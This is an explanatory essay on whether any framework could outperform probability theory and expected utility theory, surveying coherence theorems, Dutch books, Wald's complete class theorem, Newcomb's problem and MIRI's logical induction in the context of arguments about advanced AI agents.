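# Could There Be Something Better Than Probability Theory and Decision Theory, and Should AI Safety Plans Allow for It?

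## What the question asks

Probability theory and expected utility theory are the standard account of how an agent (a person, an organization or an AI system) should reason and choose under uncertainty. Probability theory covers how strongly the agent should believe things, and expected utility theory covers what it should do, given those beliefs and what it wants. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that a capable enough system will follow both, at least roughly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, defends this assumption in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that it is a good idea to run).

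The entry also includes Yudkowsky's caveat that there could be a "superior alternative to probability theory and decision theory" that breaks their rules (by decision theory he means, here, the rule of maximizing expected utility). He argues that whether such an alternative exists in principle matters more for the behavior of advanced agents than whether anyone has one now, and on that point "the human species has not been around long enough for us to be sure". To predict a specific incoherence in an advanced agent, he adds, people would need to know what the superior alternative was, and it would have to make the agent waste resources by going in circles. He also suggests that if some method of developing AI might end in catastrophe because an unknown superior alternative exists, that is perhaps a reason to worry about the method.

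The entry is undated, but Richard Ngo quoted its summary in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* on 11 February 2019, so it is at least that old.

A framework here means a rule for forming and revising beliefs together with a rule for choosing actions. The question is whether any framework could be better than the standard one, which consists of probability theory and decision theory.

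### Credences and how to revise them

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, probability theory requires an agent's credences in them to add up to 1.

Bayesian updating is the rule for revising credences when evidence comes in. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and an agent starts with a credence of 0.2 that it is two-headed (its prior) and 0.8 that it is fair. The coin is tossed and lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the agent's credence in heads before the toss was 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, of which 0.2 came from the two-headed coin. The agent's new credence that the coin is two-headed (its posterior) is therefore 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. A second head would raise it to one half and a third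 head to two thirds, while a tail at any point would reduce it to 0.

For any hypothesis H and evidence E, the calculation is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H | E) is the credence in H given E. The formula is Bayes' theorem, which John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, describes as the engine of inference for the whole Bayesian approach. "Bayesian" first referred to the theorem but now covers all the standards, including the rule for choosing actions.

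### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a companion essay by Yudkowsky, uses fruit as an example. Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take one of its apples and toss a fair coin, giving it one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the trade is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth 1, so the agent should trade.

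The numbers carry less meaning than they seem to. Doubling every utility would leave every choice as it was, and nothing in the theory tells the agent to like oranges more than apples. Nor does the theory require anyone to have numbers in mind. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible from a budget of $100 million. If he succeeds, an observer will be able to describe him as putting one consistent price on a life (say, accepting every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejecting the dearer ones), even if he would find the idea of such a price repugnant. (Options too large for the budget complicate the picture somewhat.)

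An agent is coherent if it behaves as if it held consistent probabilities and maximized the expectation of one utility function, whatever goes on inside it.

### Dominated strategies, Dutch books and money pumps

The usual argument for being coherent is that incoherent agents lose things they want. It rests on the idea of a dominated strategy. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than if she had refused every trade.

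Alice's plan was dominated, meaning that another available plan was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* defines dominance by comparing strategies across situations instead. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and is guaranteed to do better in at least one situation. Neither definition assumes expected utility theory. Seeing that Alice went wrong requires knowing only that she prefers more apples to fewer, not how many apples an orange is worth to her.

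A Dutch book applies this test to beliefs. It is a set of bets, each acceptable given the agent's credences, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails. If it buys both, it spends $1.30 and collects exactly $1.

Credences in one thing given another, which Bayesian updating relies on, are open to the same treatment. Let an agent have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, 0.7 that a match will be off if it rains, and 0.2 that it will rain and the match will be off. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. With the prices that Yudkowsky uses for a case of this form, a bettor can:

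- sell the agent ten $1 tickets on rain, at 60 cents each;
- sell it ten $1 tickets on the match being off, at 70 cents each, with a refund if it stays dry;
- buy from it ten $1 tickets on both happening, at 20 cents each.

If it stays dry, the bettor makes $4. If it rains, the bettor makes $1, whether or not the match goes ahead. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody in real life should offer to buy and sell bets at a single price. He treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument, in which the agent only has to prefer more apples to fewer.

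A money pump is the equivalent for preferences. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. In the Arbital example, a variant of one by Steve Omohundro, an agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for a taxi there. In San Francisco it would rather be in San Jose, so it pays another $50. In San Jose it would rather be in Berkeley, so it pays a third $50 to go back. It may well repeat the trip, even though staying in Berkeley dominates it, since the agent ends up where it started with $150 less.

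The agent is incoherent only if it consistently wants money or something that money buys. If it simply enjoyed taxi rides, it would have got what it wanted for its $150. Shah argues more generally, and Ngo largely agrees, that an observer with enough freedom in choosing the utility function can make any behavior look like maximization. Calling an agent incoherent therefore requires first specifying which outcomes it cares about.

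AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the general claim behind these examples, which is that an entity whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory is susceptible to losing things it values. That puts some pressure on advanced AI systems to become more coherent, but it does not imply that they must be coherent.

### What "superior" could mean

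A framework could be superior to the standard one in three quite different ways.

"Better" could mean **a better approximation** to ideal Bayesian reasoning. No real agent can carry out Bayesian reasoning exactly, because there are too many possibilities to consider. At best it uses a bounded analogue, a method that fits its limited computing power but makes mistakes an ideal reasoner would not. For example, under the rules of probability, a statement A can never be less likely than A and B together. But suppose A is a mathematical theorem and B is a lemma that helps to prove it. A bounded reasoner may give A a low probability when asked about it alone, then give A and B together a higher one because the lemma helps it see a route to a proof. A method that made fewer of these mistakes with the same computing power would be an improvement, but exact probability theory would still be the standard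 for judging it.

A new framework might contain the old one as a special case. Bradley, in a thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty, argues for imprecise probabilities, which represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability measures. Engineers, for example, have to design flood defenses before anyone knows the future distribution of floods. A single precise credence in a severe flood may imply more knowledge than they have, so they might use a range from 0.1 to 0.4. Ordinary probability theory is the special case in which the set contains only one measure.

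**A rival.** The new framework might recommend beliefs or choices that Bayesian standards condemn as incoherent, and serve the agent better all the same.

The Allais paradox illustrates such a conflict. In experiments, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. When a separate group is offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most prefer the $5 million gamble. If u is utility and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires 0.5 × u($1 million) to be less than 0.45 × u($5 million). Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives the opposite of the first, so no utility function allows both preferences.

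Yudkowsky blames the result on the subjects' choices rather than on the axioms, which some people at first thought were wrong. He offers a money pump as proof. A coin toss decides whether the subject gets to play. Before the toss, the subject pays a penny to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million one. If the toss lets the subject play, the $1 million option is now certain, so the subject pays another penny to switch back. A better theory would have to depart from expected utility theory somewhere, as these subjects do, but still leave its users better off.

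Yudkowsky's caveat concerns a rival of this sort, since its heading specifies an alternative that is "Bayesian-incoherent". Much of the disagreement about the caveat comes from mixing the three meanings. Some people argue that a superior alternative exists because no agent can do exact Bayesian calculations, but that shows only that every agent needs approximations. Others dismiss the possibility of a rival because any improvement would turn out to be a better approximation, which assumes the point in dispute.

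The line between a wider theory and a rival is harder to draw. Suppose again that an agent's probabilities for a severe flood range from 0.1 to 0.4, and that it accepts a bet only if every measure in its set favors the bet. The agent will refuse to buy a $1 ticket on a flood at 20 cents and refuse to sell one at 30 cents. If it values money evenly, no single credence explains both refusals, because the first requires a credence of at most 0.2 and the second requires one of at least 0.3. A strict Bayesian could call this agent incoherent, although it has lost nothing by declining both bets. Whether such a proposal extends the standard framework or competes with it depends partly on what one means by "coherent".

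The caveat also differs from two others in the same Arbital entry, neither of which depends on a better framework existing. The space of possible minds is large, so Yudkowsky thinks it very likely that some highly optimized designs depart from Bayesian reasoning. A developer might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with a lot of computing power and then stop it from improving itself, which could leave its incoherence in place. In neither case is the agent capable because of its incoherence.

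### Four views

Opinions on whether a superior rival could exist fall into four broad groups.

- **No better framework is possible.** Yudkowsky comes close to this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he describes expected utility as the only structure on which a large family of theorems converges, though he offers it as an "interim answer".
- **People are already building better frameworks.** The essay *Radical Probabilism* belongs here, with its hope for practical reasoning tools "explicitly violating Bayes' law".
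- **It is too early to know.** This is the position of the caveat itself, which rests on how short a time humanity has had to look.
- **No single framework is best.** Vaden Masrani, in *The Credence Assumption*, denies that the rules of probability are laws of rational belief, while leaving room for probability as a useful instrument.

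## The case that no better framework is possible

The view that nothing could improve on the standard framework rests on a group of mathematical results that Yudkowsky calls coherence theorems, the best known of which date from the 1930s to the 1950s. They show that an agent meeting modest requirements, such as never accepting a guaranteed loss, must act as if it has probabilities, utilities or both. Theorems about ideal agents do not settle how a real AI system will behave, so Yudkowsky adds an argument about what happens to wasteful behavior as people, or the system itself, keep improving the system.

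### Theorems about belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti started from the price at which a person would take either side of a bet. Philosophers call his result the Dutch book theorem. As Albanese (2026) states it in *Constructive Probability*, a person's prices are safe from a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss, if and only if those prices fit some assignment of probabilities.

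Half of the proof is short. If the prices fit an assignment of probabilities, every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero. So does every combination of those bets, which means no combination can lose money in every case.

The other half uses geometry. A ticket that pays $1 on heads, bought for 60 cents, gains 40 cents on heads and loses 60 cents on tails, so it can be plotted as the point (0.4, −0.6). Buying or selling more tickets moves the point along a line through zero. That line never enters the region where the buyer gains on both heads and tails, and the direction perpendicular to it, (0.6, 0.4), gives the probabilities of heads and tails. With more bets and more states, the line becomes a plane or something larger. Either some combination of bets can win and cannot lose, or there is a perpendicular direction whose coordinates are all positive. Scaled to add up to 1, those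 coordinates are probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the person is willing to buy or sell bets at a single price, in any quantity, and values each extra dollar equally. *Probabilism*, a chapter on Bayesian decision theory, makes the last assumption explicit by setting utility equal to money. Yudkowsky tries to make the argument without a bookmaker. Suppose an agent's credences in three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, add up to only 0.9. Someone offers it 1.1 apples in each of the three cases in exchange for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples and turns it down, although it would have gained a tenth of an apple whatever happened.

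Cox's theorem supports probability theory without relying on bets. It assumes that an agent measures how plausible a statement is by a single number, and that equivalent statements get the same number. It also assumes that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and on that of B once A is known. Given some technical conditions, the agent's numbers must then be probabilities, possibly on a different scale, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius are different scales for temperature.

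The main step concerns three statements taken together. An agent can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. Both routes must give the same answer, and once the numbers are suitably relabeled, only multiplication guarantees this. Yudkowsky describes the theorem in terms of evidence, saying that learning A and then B should leave the agent with the same beliefs as learning B and then A. The theorem doesn't cover how to act. It also doesn't refute someone who rejects its starting point, such as an advocate of probability ranges, who denies that one number is enough to represent a belief.

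### Theorems about choice

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, took probabilities for granted and derived utilities. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so that it prefers one of them or is indifferent.
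- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a cycle.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities never causes an abrupt reversal of preference.
- Independence: if the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, it also prefers a mixture of L and some third lottery to the same mixture of M and that third lottery.

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, it ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

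Building the function shows how the axioms do this. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, such as winning an orange, continuity guarantees a probability at which the agent is indifferent between the orange and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. If that probability is 0.7, the orange has a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to an overall chance of getting the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher one. Critics mostly attack completeness and independence, and the Allais choices violate the latter.

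Joyce explains that Leonard Savage, an American statistician, wanted to justify maximizing expected utility from plausible claims about rational preference, without assuming the rule in advance. Savage described an act as a list of consequences, one for each state of the world, and laid down postulates for an agent's preferences among acts. If the preferences satisfy these postulates, the agent ranks acts by expected utility, using probabilities for events and utilities for consequences that are both derived from those preferences.

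In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann trace two of the postulates to an informal idea of dominance. The first is that states in which two acts have the same consequence should not affect the choice between them. For example, if two job offers would work out identically in a recession, the choice should depend only on how they would work out if there is no recession. The second is that the agent's ranking of consequences should not change with the state.

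A recent result has weakened the link between Savage's theorem and the avoidance of waste. According to *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, published in April 2026, an agent can satisfy all of his axioms and still be indifferent between an act and another that is better in every state. This can happen because the axioms require infinitely many states and allow the agent to judge every conceivable act. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each state then has a probability of zero, even though together they have a probability of 1, which is possible because Savage's probabilities only have to add up over finitely many events. Now suppose one act is better than another by 1 unit of utility in state 1, by a half in state 2, by a third in state 3, and so on. The first thousand states have a combined probability of zero, and in every later state the difference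 is less than a thousandth, so the expected difference is at most a thousandth. The same reasoning works for any finite number of states, so the expected difference must be zero, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts.

*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, reaches the same conclusion about improvements that shrink toward zero. Neither result shows that expected utility is wrong. The problem goes away if the agent assigns probabilities only to a restricted class of events and those probabilities also add up over infinite lists of mutually exclusive events. Most applied work already makes both assumptions. But this repair gives up Savage's aim of covering every act, so his theorem alone cannot support the strongest version of the view.

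### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, but admits he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) compared procedures for making decisions from data by their risk, which is the expected loss from their mistakes in each possible state of the world. A procedure is Bayesian if it minimizes the average risk under some prior. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for every non-Bayesian procedure there is a Bayesian one with no greater risk in any state.

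*Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, proves that with finitely many states and actions, every undominated plan is optimal under some prior. Conversely, a plan that is optimal under a prior that gives every state nonzero probability is never dominated.

Two states are enough to see why. Let p be the probability of the first state, and measure payoffs in utility.

| Plan | Payoff in the first state | Payoff in the second state | Expected utility |
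|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose at first that only A, B and C are available. Neither A nor B dominates C, because C pays more than A in the second state and more than B in the first. But the agent could toss a fair coin and follow A on heads and B on tails. That pays 5 on average in either state, which is more than C pays. C is also not optimal under any prior, because for any p, either A or B has an expected utility of at least 5.

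When D is added, no mixture of A and B dominates it. An agent that follows A with probability q, and B otherwise, gets 10q on average in the first state and 10(1 − q) in the second. These add up to 10, so they cannot both reach 6. Some priors also favor D. It does at least as well as A when p is at most 0.6 and at least as well as B when p is at least 0.4, so it is optimal whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

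In the general proof, each plan is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states. The plans and all their mixtures fill a region without dents. If a plan is undominated, that region does not overlap with the set of points that would improve on the plan, so a straight line (or, with more states, a plane) can separate the two. The tilt of the line gives the prior. For example, the line through D and A gives the first state a probability of 0.6, the line through D and B gives it 0.4, and any line through D with a tilt in between also works.

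Suppose a rival framework never mentions probabilities. In any decision that fits the theorem's assumptions, either some Bayesian would have chosen the plan it recommends, or that plan is dominated, which means the framework's users could do better by their own standards.

The theorem applies to whole plans, which makes it stricter than it looks. An agent that always picks the option with the highest worst-case payoff will choose D over A and B. It then has to choose, with no new information about the state, between E, which pays 100 in the first state and 5 in the second, and F, which pays 6 in both. It picks F. A Bayesian could make either of these choices, but not both with the same prior, because F is optimal only if the probability of the first state is below about 1%, and B would then be better than D. The agent ends up with 12 in either state, whereas B and E together would have paid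 100 in the first state and 15 in the second. A cautious agent can avoid this by considering both decisions at once, and by the theorem, some single prior then fits its overall plan.

*Complete Class* argues for using Wald's theorem instead of Dutch books and money pumps because the theorem concerns the options an agent actually has. This also makes it the best support for the view that no better framework is possible. Being willing to bet is not the same as believing, and it is unclear why an agent should change its real decisions because of losses in imaginary games. With Wald's theorem, a critic can help the agent by pointing to a better plan, without needing to exploit the agent.

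A Bayesian can still do worse than other agents. If only A, B and C are available, a Bayesian who gives the first state a probability of 0.3 will choose B and get nothing if that state holds, while someone who irrationally sticks to C will get 4. The theorem guarantees that an improvement on C exists, but it does not determine which prior to have, and a bad prior can lead to large losses.

The weights also don't have to be beliefs. *Complete Class* replaces the possible states with people and uses the same mathematics to show that an undominated group choice maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Here the weights measure each person's influence. Treating them as an agent's credences in the ordinary case is an interpretation, though a natural one.

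The argument also assumes that the true state is on the agent's list, which critics doubt for any agent smaller than its world. It further assumes that the agent can mix plans at random and average the payoffs, which seems to presuppose probability and utility. *Complete Class* sketches a way around this second problem. It includes the results of the coin tosses used to mix plans in the state of the world, and argues that violating independence then means choosing a dominated plan. The essay presents this as an outline, not a finished proof, and notes that the case for Bayesian methods is weaker when there are infinitely many possibilities.

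### From theorems to powerful agents

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of these results. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he compares them to spotlights that all shine on one structure. He argues that a single theorem's conclusion might depend on one odd assumption, but it would be a strange coincidence if dozens of derivations with different assumptions reached the same wrong answer. He says he knows less than 5% of the variants, and he describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments rather than proofs.

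The agreement between these theorems is stronger evidence the more independent their derivations are, and some of them are closely related. The proofs of the Dutch book theorem and of the finite complete class theorem both depend on separating two regions with a line or a plane. Albanese treats de Finetti's theorem, the basic theorem of Bayesian statistics and a basic theorem of finance as one theorem with three names. Savage's rule about irrelevant states plays much the same role as the independence axiom. Cox's theorem provides more independent evidence, since it uses neither bets nor payoffs, but it covers only belief. There are therefore fewer independent arguments than theorems, though still more than one. New theorems continue to appear, such as the one in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, from April 2026. An agent is reflectively stable, roughly,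 if it would not want to replace its own way of making decisions.

According to Arbital, a serious rival to the standard framework would need a bounded analogue that could plausibly describe a powerful agent's uncertainty. It would also need its own coherence theorems showing that agents who depart from it harm themselves. Yudkowsky thinks nothing substantially different from the standard framework has both.

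Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, is a useful test of that claim. In Levine's account, the agent has no utility function. It has a probability distribution over the observations it would like to make, and it acts to make its observations unsurprising under that distribution. An agent that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C, for example, finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Much of this translates into standard probability and decision theory. If the agent is free to hold any belief, its updates are exactly Bayesian. Preferring unsurprising observations is the same as maximizing expected utility, where an observation's utility is the logarithm of its desired probability. The remaining part is a bonus for gaining information, which Levine describes as a substitute for planning ahead that takes less computation. Active inference therefore looks more like an analogue of the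 standard framework for agents with limited computation than a rival to it.

The last part of the argument is that optimization, meaning any process that keeps improving a system, tends to remove wasteful behavior even if nobody cares about rationality. The agent that spent $150 on taxis may notice that it is short of money and change its behavior, or its programmers may notice first. Training that rewards success, natural selection and competitive markets all tend to favor whatever wastes less. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* similarly distinguishes an agent's own reasons to reform from the reasons of whoever designs or selects it. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the main way of training AI agents, gives them an explicit objective by scoring their actions with a number, but he warns that a trained agent often does not adopt that score as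 its own goal. Tests on current AI systems provide some evidence of how strong these pressures are in practice.

Yudkowsky concludes only that a sufficiently optimized agent will look coherent to people, whatever happens inside it, because no one removes the waste unless it is visible and easy to fix.

The argument from optimization pressure cannot rule out a better framework on its own, because optimization pushes agents toward whatever works best, whether that is expected utility theory or something else. The case against a better framework therefore has to rest on the theorems and on the lack of competitors so far.

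The argument also assumes that powerful agents will have been through enough optimization. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) makes this claim about agents powerful enough to affect humanity's survival, and Yudkowsky gave it a probability of 75%. That figure is not his probability that such agents will be coherent or that no better framework exists.

Two reasons support the claim. First, the practical ways of building a powerful agent tend to involve a lot of optimization. Second, an agent that became powerful without it would probably start to optimize itself. The exception mentioned earlier, a powerful system that runs fixed algorithms and cannot improve itself, would have to be built without much optimization and then never start to optimize itself. The page presents the second condition as harder to meet. It does not define strong and general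 optimization, and a reader on Arbital wondered whether "general" meant optimization along many dimensions or toward general intelligence. Without a definition, the 75% is hard to interpret.

Yudkowsky concedes that some highly optimized designs will very likely be exceptions to the argument, and Arbital describes one way this could happen. A method of development might be powerful enough to produce an advanced agent but fail to detect one particular kind of incoherence. The agent would keep that flaw as long as its own efforts at self-improvement also missed it. So the conclusion is a default expectation about advanced agents, not a law that holds for all of them.

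### Proof or definition

A defender of the standard framework might try to argue for it without theorems. Calling one method better than another requires comparing their results. Because results are uncertain, the fair comparison is an average of how good the possible results are, weighted by how likely they are, which is expected utility. Any better method would therefore have higher expected utility, so someone who maximizes expected utility would already have a reason to adopt it.

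As a proof, this is circular. If "better" means "higher in expected utility", then no discovery could count against the framework, but only because of how its defender defines the word. That definition would have made Savage's project pointless, since he wanted a justification that did not presuppose its conclusion. A similar worry applies to credences. *Probabilism* describes as promising the view that a credence is, in part, a disposition to make the choices that maximize expected utility. If so, it is less surprising that agents with credences ought to maximize expected utility.

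Dominance is a fairer test because it does not assume expected utility theory, but it settles very few disagreements. None of A, B and D dominates another, so a Bayesian who prefers A and a cautious agent who prefers D have no neutral way to decide who is right.

Some philosophers would settle the matter by asking which agents end up better off. Their usual example is Newcomb's problem. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) uses a version from the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a rich psychologist who is very good at predicting people offers you $1,000. He has already decided, on the previous Friday, whether to put $1,000,000 into your bank account. He deposited the money if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept.

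Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes, you should accept. Nothing you do on Monday can change what happened on Friday, and accepting leaves you $1,000 richer either way. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it indicates, you should refuse, because people who refuse usually find a million dollars in their account. If the psychologist is right 99% of the time, people who refuse get $990,000 on average and people who accept get $11,000. Those who refuse can ask those who accept "why ain'cha rich?", a common phrase in this debate.

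Evidential decision theory loses this advantage if the psychologist tells you whether he has paid before you answer. Both theories then recommend taking the $1,000, and since he can predict this, followers of both tend to miss out on the million. People whose theory recommends refusing the $1,000 even in this case tend to get the million.

Greene thinks the two sides disagree about what they are testing. A test of acts holds the deposit fixed and compares accepting with refusing, and accepting wins by $1,000. A test of decision theories lets the psychologist respond to the theory that each person follows, and theories that recommend refusing win by a wide margin. Greene favors judging a theory by its results, as a pharmacologist judges a drug, rather than deducing it from axioms. (The experiments are thought experiments, whose results follow from the description of the problem.)

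He finds a precedent in the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Under the standard theory, heads and tails are equivalent, so the players choose at random and win half the time. Real people mostly say heads, so they win more often. Schelling concluded that it is rational to follow the best available rule, whatever the reasoning behind it.

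This debate somewhat weakens the claim that any better method must be better in expected utility. Choosing each act for its expected utility is different from having the decision theory with the highest expected utility. An agent could do worse by the framework's own measure because it applies the framework to each act in turn. A different rule for choosing acts could then be better in expected utility and still be a genuine rival to the framework.

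The measure itself mostly survives the debate. Greene's allies also compare theories by how well their followers can expect to do, which is an average weighted by probability. Greene says that refusing the $1,000 is compatible with defining expected utility in causal terms. He also needs a source of probabilities. He describes a situation in which the agent's beliefs, including its probabilities, are free of error, and then works out who succeeds on average. If an agent has no precise probabilities, it is less clear which average to take. The ranking of theories also depends on which problems an agent is likely to meet, because a psychologist who rewarded people for accepting the $1,000 would reverse it. A framework that rejected averages and judged plans by, for example, their worst outcomes would lose this contest by its opponent's standard, but would lose by its own only where its choices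 were dominated.

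## The case that better frameworks are already being built

Some researchers think the standard framework fails because every real agent is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. An exact Bayesian must know every logical consequence of its beliefs and include a complete description of the world among its hypotheses, and no computer can do either. The usual theory of AI agents also assumes that the world doesn't depend on the agent's decision rule, which is false when people or other AI systems try to predict the agent. Logical induction, from 2016, deals with an agent's uncertainty about the logical consequences of its beliefs. Infra-Bayesianism, from 2020, deals mainly with the lack of a complete description of the world among the agent's hypotheses.

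### Uncertainty about logic

An AI system might contradict itself by giving theorem A a probability of 0.3 when asked about it alone, then giving 0.5 to the claim that A and lemma B are both true, although it has observed nothing new.

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a full-blown fallacy, because the system never explicitly holds both numbers at the same time. If someone asked about A again, it would presumably raise its first answer. Still, an observer could point to two answers that no single assignment of probabilities allows. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that advanced agents will strictly obey some bounded version of Bayesian reasoning that includes a theory of logical uncertainty, but concedes that this theory is a large missing piece.

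Probability theory cannot represent reasonable uncertainty about a calculation that an agent hasn't done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7, but the agent hasn't worked it out. Because a mathematical truth follows from any statement, "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7. A statement must be at least as likely as any statement that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who hadn't done the calculation would put the probability of a 7 at 10%.

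The Dutch book argument has the same flaw. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 7 can pay the agent 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is a 7. The agent is certain to lose 90 cents, because the digit could not have been anything else. An agent would have to know all logical truths to be safe from every such bet. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed this out in 1990. He and Ian Hacking, who wrote about the problem in 1967, both called for a weaker requirement.

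### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such framework. They treat an agent's credences as market prices for tickets, each of which pays $1 if a particular statement is true. Every day the agent posts its prices and has to buy or sell at them, while a slow process keeps publishing proofs. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, gives a community of mathematicians and computer programmers as an example of such a process.

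A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. Its wealth on a given day depends on which statements are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate it under every assignment of truth and falsity that is consistent, by simple logic, with the proofs published by then. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A market satisfies the **logical induction criterion** if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

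Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a proof appears on day 20. A trader that buys one ticket a day has at most $10 at stake by then. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose someone proves that at least one of C and D is true, though neither can be proved alone. If C costs 20 cents and D costs 30 cents, ten tickets on each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

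A trader can make a profit without exploiting the market. For example, it might buy 10 tickets and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100, then with 1,000. This isn't exploitation because the trader's possible losses grow with every round.

Traders must also respond smoothly to prices. Otherwise, the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" would make it impossible to set a price. The statement is true at any price below 50 cents, so a trader should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so the trader should sell. A trader that can't jump straight from buying to selling must do neither at some price, so that price can be set.

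This also explains how an algorithm can satisfy the criterion. It works through a list of all the efficient traders, adding more each day. It gives each one a budget and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. It then finds prices at which the large trader can make at most a tiny profit, which the smoothness rule guarantees exist. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too. Since the large trader can't, none of them can.

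### What the criterion guarantees

The algorithm had to meet only two requirements, that a computer could run it and that no efficient trader could exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these requirements imply ten other properties that people had proposed as marks of good reasoning about logic. Many of the proofs show that a trader could exploit the prices if they lacked one of these properties.

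For example, every price eventually settles, because if one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The settled prices are coherent probabilities, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0. Similar reasoning applies to the lemma example. If A costs 30 cents and "A and B" costs 50 cents on the same day, a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep at least 20 cents whatever the truth is, because "A and B" never pays out unless A does. The algorithm might make this mistake on some days, but in the long run it cannot keep pricing "A and B" above A.

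The algorithm can also assign reasonable credences to claims before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and running it on the number n takes far longer than n days. After seeing enough early cases, the algorithm gives a high credence by day n to the claim that the output for n will be 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the algorithm's credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows.

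*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter paper on the same work, compares the algorithm with the universal semimeasure, an ideal predictor that no computer can run. The ideal predictor does at least as well as any computable one, up to a constant amount of error. In the limit, the algorithm's prices do as well as the ideal predictor, up to a constant, and give positive probability to some sequences to which the ideal predictor gives zero probability. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

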